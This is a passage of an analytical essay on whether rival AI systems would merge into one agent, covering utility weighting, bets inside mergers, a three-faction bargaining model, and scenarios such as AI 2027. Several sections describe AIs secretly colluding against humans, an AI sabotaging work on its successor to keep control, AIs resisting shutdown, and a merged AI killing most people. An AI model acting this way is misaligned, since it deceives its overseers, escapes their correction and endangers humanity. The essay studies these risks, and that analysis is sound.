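A combined goal needs a rule for trading one party's wishes against another's. The usual proposal comes from the economist John Harsanyi. It represents each party's goals by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the party likes better. With two parties, the successor would maximise the expected value of

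*w*U<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*)U<sub>2</sub>,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1.

The AI researchers Critch and Russell (2017) describe the theorem behind this proposal, Harsanyi's theorem, in *Servant of Many Masters*. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. The theorem implies that when the parties share the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum for some fixed weights. But it does not determine which weights are fair, so the parties still have to bargain over them.

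A faction's weight in the successor's utility function can also differ from the share of resources its goals receive. Suppose two factions divide 100 units of computing power, and each values every additional unit equally. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor gives all 100 units to the first faction's goals, because each unit adds 0.6 to the weighted sum there and only 0.4 if it goes to the second's. If each faction's utility is instead the logarithm of its share, so that each extra unit adds less, the same weights produce a split of 60 and 40. Doubling every number in a faction's utility function also doubles its influence on the sum, even though it doesn't change what the faction would choose alone. The factions would therefore have to agree on what they wanted the successor to do before they could choose the weights.

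### Bets inside a merger

Critch and Russell show that fixed weights stop working when the parties have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour.

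If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. No fixed weights can produce it. Cutting the cake in half always scores 20 in the weighted sum, while giving it all to Alice scores 30 times her weight. She gets the whole cake only if her weight is at least two thirds, and if her weight is above two thirds, she gets it whatever its colour.

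Under the rule that Critch and Russell derive, the agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake. Dai had proposed averaging the parties' beliefs as well as their goals. With equal weights, his rule always cuts the cake in half, which both Alice and Bob consider worse than the bet.

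A series of small bets could greatly change a merger. Suppose two factions begin with equal weights, and the first repeatedly assigns a 60% chance to events that the second considers 40% likely. The ratio of the first faction's weight to the second's grows by half when such an event happens and shrinks by a third when it does not. Once the first faction has been right two more times than it has been wrong, it has 69% of the weight, enough to win the whole cake in the example above. With ten more successes than failures, it outweighs the second by 58 to 1.

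The losing party would have agreed to these terms because it expected to win. Critch and Russell point out that the agreement works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. Unlike a state disappointed with its alliance, a faction that had shut itself down could not leave a merger. Critch and Russell's result also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Factions that pooled their evidence might come to agree on most things, and then the weights would hardly change.

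Critch mainly wanted this work to help people avoid an arms race. Two countries might prefer to share one powerful AI if each thought it would benefit more from joint ownership than from building its own.

### Why some writers expect one agent

Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level a singleton. The term covers Wendt's world state, a world empire and an AI that controls everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues mainly that one project might gain such a lead that it could disable the others. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation by Wu (2022), sets out Bostrom's reasons. Human organisations lose efficiency as they grow because their members have their own interests, and employees leak secrets to competitors. An AI whose parts share one goal would have neither problem. Bostrom also considers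 whether several powers could later form a singleton by treaty.

Dai's argument concerns that second possibility. He suggests that if merging takes fewer resources than trading, any society of AIs may voluntarily become a singleton without one of them winning first. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the ideal merger from the AIs' point of view, in which they read each other's code, agree on terms that give each as much control over the future as it can expect, and adopt a shared utility function.

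Yudkowsky and Soares think it is "a hard call" whether a single AI would emerge. They think one AI could dominate through an early breakthrough, or several could build a joint successor or find a way to fuse their minds. If AIs could not understand each other well enough to trust each other, they might redesign themselves to be easier to understand.

*AI 2027* describes such a scenario in detail. An American AI called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, each have goals their makers did not intend. They secretly agree to support each other against humans, then persuade their governments to build up their armed forces. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments believe it will serve both countries, but it inherits the two AIs' goals.

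An appendix explains how two sides could make such a replacement without trusting each other. They replace their old computers, a few at a time, with new ones that run the joint successor, and each side monitors the other. If one side cheats after 30% of the work, it has to fight the other side and the 30% of its own computers that now obey the treaty. If the sides began with 100 units each, the cheating side has 70 units against 130, or 50 against 150 if it cheats halfway through. The successor would also help find any old computers that either side had hidden. The risk is therefore greatest at the start, when the two sides are equal and one may decide to strike before the replacement begins.

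### Reasons to doubt it

Wu thinks rival AIs could coexist for a long time, because competitors might catch up before a leader could use its advantage, and because defending against a new technology usually takes less time than conquering the world with it. The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s did not give the United States control of the world. These are reasonable objections to the idea that one AI will conquer the rest, but they are weaker objections to a voluntary merger, because rivals of similar strength have the most to lose by fighting.

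AIs may also not have goals they could combine. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* argues that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that without them, proposing a merger of utility functions makes little more sense for AIs than for people. A neural network might pursue some ends consistently without storing them as a formula. Two such networks could still write instructions for a successor in ordinary language, as governments do in treaties, but they would have to trust the successor's interpretation.

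The greatest obstacle to merging may be that a faction building a successor has to make sure the successor will want what it is supposed to want, which is the same problem that human developers have with AI. The appendix to *AI 2027* says that designing a treaty-bound superintelligence is impossible today, and would become easy only once someone had solved that problem. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, thinks the scenario underestimates how much an AI would fear its successor. An AI might deliberately do poor work on its replacement to keep control. Gatlen also finds the deal between the American and Chinese AIs implausible, because their power is unequal and negotiating would be difficult. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs are not entirely sure that their enforcer will keep the bargain, even after they have built it.

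If AIs cannot reliably pass on their goals, every faction that merges risks creating a successor that does not share its goals. A faction might still accept that risk if the alternative was a war it expected to lose.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether advanced AI must consist of minds with lasting goals. He proposes organising it as many specialised services. Some would suggest plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose which plans to follow. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints part of his report, collusion among such systems is easier when they are few, alike and able to communicate freely, and when the plot can succeed without all of them. It is harder when there are many different systems with limited contact, any one of which could expose the rest.

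Suppose a plot fails unless every system joins, and each system has a 90% chance of joining. If they decide independently, three systems will all join 73% of the time, but twenty will only 12% of the time. Twenty copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, however, so the protection Drexler describes depends on how different the systems are.

Drexler and the writers who expect mergers are partly describing different situations. Kokotajlo's ten minds, each with a million copies and control over its own resources, would meet most of the conditions that Drexler says favour collusion. A company could avoid those conditions by dividing its AI into separate services, though competition may push it towards using one capable agent for everything.

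The philosopher Joe Carlsmith leaves the matter more open. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he says humans could lose control through the combined effect of many AI systems seeking power, whether or not those systems coordinate. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he treats cooperation between AIs with different goals as one possible reason for them to deceive their developers, but his main argument does not depend on it. On this view, humans could still be in danger even if AIs turn out to be bad at merging.

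### An illustration with three factions

An invented example shows when all the factions would merge and when some would combine against the rest. Factions A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 of 100 units. Any two can defeat the third and take what it has, but fighting destroys a share *d* of the total, so the winners have 100(1 − *d*) to divide.

Before the three can merge, they must agree how much of the total each one's goals will receive. Call these amounts *a*, *b* and *c*. No pair will prefer to break away and fight if

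*a* + *b*, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* are all at least 100(1 − *d*).

Adding the three conditions counts every faction twice, so 200 must be at least 300(1 − *d*), which requires *d* to be at least one third.

The conditions also mean that nobody can receive more than 100*d* units, because the other two would then gain by attacking. If fighting destroys exactly one third of the total, only an equal division is safe. If it destroys 35%, A would have to give at least 5 of its 40 units to C. If it destroys 40%, the existing holdings are safe. A's greater strength does not get it a larger share when war destroys little, because either rival can defeat it with the other's help.

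If fighting destroys only 20%, no division satisfies every pair. Suppose the winners divide the remaining 80 units in proportion to what each contributed, a rule the sociologist William Gamson proposed for coalitions in 1961.

| Winning pair | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 42.7 | 37.3 | 0 |
| A and C | 49.2 | 0 | 30.8 |
| B and C | 0 | 46.7 | 33.3 |

B and C each do best by joining the other, so the two weaker factions combine against the strongest, as Waltz would expect. An ordinary alliance between them would be fragile, because A could offer C 40 of the 80 units to change sides, and B could then make a better offer to either A or C. If B and C merge before A can make its offer, their balancing against A becomes permanent, because A has nobody left to bribe.

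A merged pair might not have to fight, and in that case the threshold for agreement among all three is higher than one third. The remaining faction would lose everything in a war, so it might surrender most of its holdings to avoid one. If the two sides split equally what they save by not fighting, the pair ends up with 100 − 50*d*. All three can then agree on a division only if *d* is at least two thirds. Each faction also has reason to hurry, since the other two may merge first if it hesitates.

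More factions make a general merger even harder. With five factions, any three of which can defeat the other two, the original threshold rises from one third to two fifths. It approaches one half as the number of factions grows.

Similarly, in the 2026 scenario, two AIs with unintended goals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, join forces against the United States and its AI, Elara-3, which shares its makers' aims. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war. But Elara-3 and the people it serves dread the destruction more than their opponents do, so Elara-3 settles for a quarter of the resources in space, while Deep-2 takes half and Agent-4 a quarter. Fearon's bargaining range gives the same result, because a side that suffers more from war will accept a smaller share to avoid it. An AI that cared about human lives would therefore bargain at a disadvantage against AIs that did not.

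### What changes from Wendt's route

Losses from conflict push the three factions towards a common agent, just as the growing destructiveness of war pushes Wendt's states towards a world state. But the factions can merge without recognising one another as equals or developing any sense of "we". In the stag hunt, Wendt's theory required interaction to raise *w*, the weight that each state puts on its neighbour's payoff. Two AIs that adopted the sum of their goals would set *w* to 1 at once. A joint successor would also remove the question of trust, because only one player would remain.

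The merger would also avoid some of the instability that Wendt finds in unequal unions. He expects subordinate peoples to resist until they win equal standing, but a faction that received poor terms, or lost its bets inside the merger, could not resist because it would no longer exist as a separate agent. An unfair union could therefore last, particularly if the successor could preserve its goals as reliably as the earlier discussion of permanent AI rule suggests.

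More advanced weapons would not necessarily help unite all the factions. The outcome in the example depends on how much fighting destroys (*d*), which AI could raise or lower. A war with nuclear or biological weapons might ruin most of what the factions wanted. But a faction that hacked into its rival's data centres could capture them intact, and if *d* became small, two factions would have more to gain by combining against the third. Wendt's ratchet depends on better weapons making war more harmful for everyone. Where they make conquest easier, the winners could form a singleton by eliminating the losers.

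### Humans outside the bargain

Some people hope that rival AIs would check one another and so protect humans. Wu argues that one AI might stop another from exterminating people if it thought the extermination would benefit its rival. The economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few useful skills, but they can live well if the inhabitants respect property rights. Hanson argues that people could prosper if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves.

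In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even AIs that did need laws would have no reason to extend them to people. A farmer's neighbours do not consider him a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and still take everything humans owned.

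European colonial history gives some support to both sides. In 1884 and 1885, governments that distrusted one another met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa, without any African ruler taking part. They went to war with each other thirty years later, but their rivalry had not protected the people they colonised. Siam, now Thailand, had to give up large territories, but Britain and France left it independent as a buffer between their colonies. Its survival depended on the two powers remaining rivals and on each preferring an independent Siam to a common border.

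Humans would also need enough power to affect the result. Suppose they are a fourth party in the example, holding 5 units beside the factions' 40, 35 and 25. They can never turn a losing side into a winning one, so no faction has any reason to offer them anything. They would need more than 20 units to let A defeat B and C together. Luxembourg was in a similar position in the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. It had one of the 17 votes in the Council, and a majority decision usually needed 12. Every other member had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome when 12 were needed.

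People have far more than 5 units today, since they control the power stations, factories and armies on which AI depends. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 avoids an open coup at first because humans could still shut it down. Rival AIs would have reason to seek human help as long as that help could decide which of them won. People would lose this leverage as they handed over industry and weapons, and rivalry might make them do so faster. The blogger xuenay (2016) warns that humans who tried to play superintelligent AIs against each other could be harmed in the conflict or be manipulated themselves. Having more AI projects also makes it more likely that at least one will lose control of its system. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%.

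The agreement alone would not protect people either. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could design a successor that AIs would trust, or tell an honest design from one that would cheat humans. In *AI 2027*, inspectors confirm that the old chips are gone, but the governments cannot verify the goals of the new AI, Consensus-1. It waits until it no longer needs people and then kills almost all of them.

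The 2026 scenario ends better for humans because Elara-3 bargains on their behalf. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could work in principle. If people could make one AI in ten care about them in the right way, they might get a tenth of the universe through those AIs' share of the deal. But Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near a 10% success rate, and that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange goals would be no safer than one. Even in the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 represents only the United States and its allies. China's government also trusts the jointly built enforcer, but the Americans later help to overthrow that government.

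Developers might try to prevent a hostile merger by building AIs that let people shut them down or change their goals. Dai points out that such an AI would have great difficulty merging with one that did not accept the same control, since people might later alter the merged AI. This difficulty would help keep humans involved in the bargaining, but it would also put the controllable AI at a disadvantage if its less controllable rivals could merge. The safeguard would therefore work best if every leading developer adopted it.
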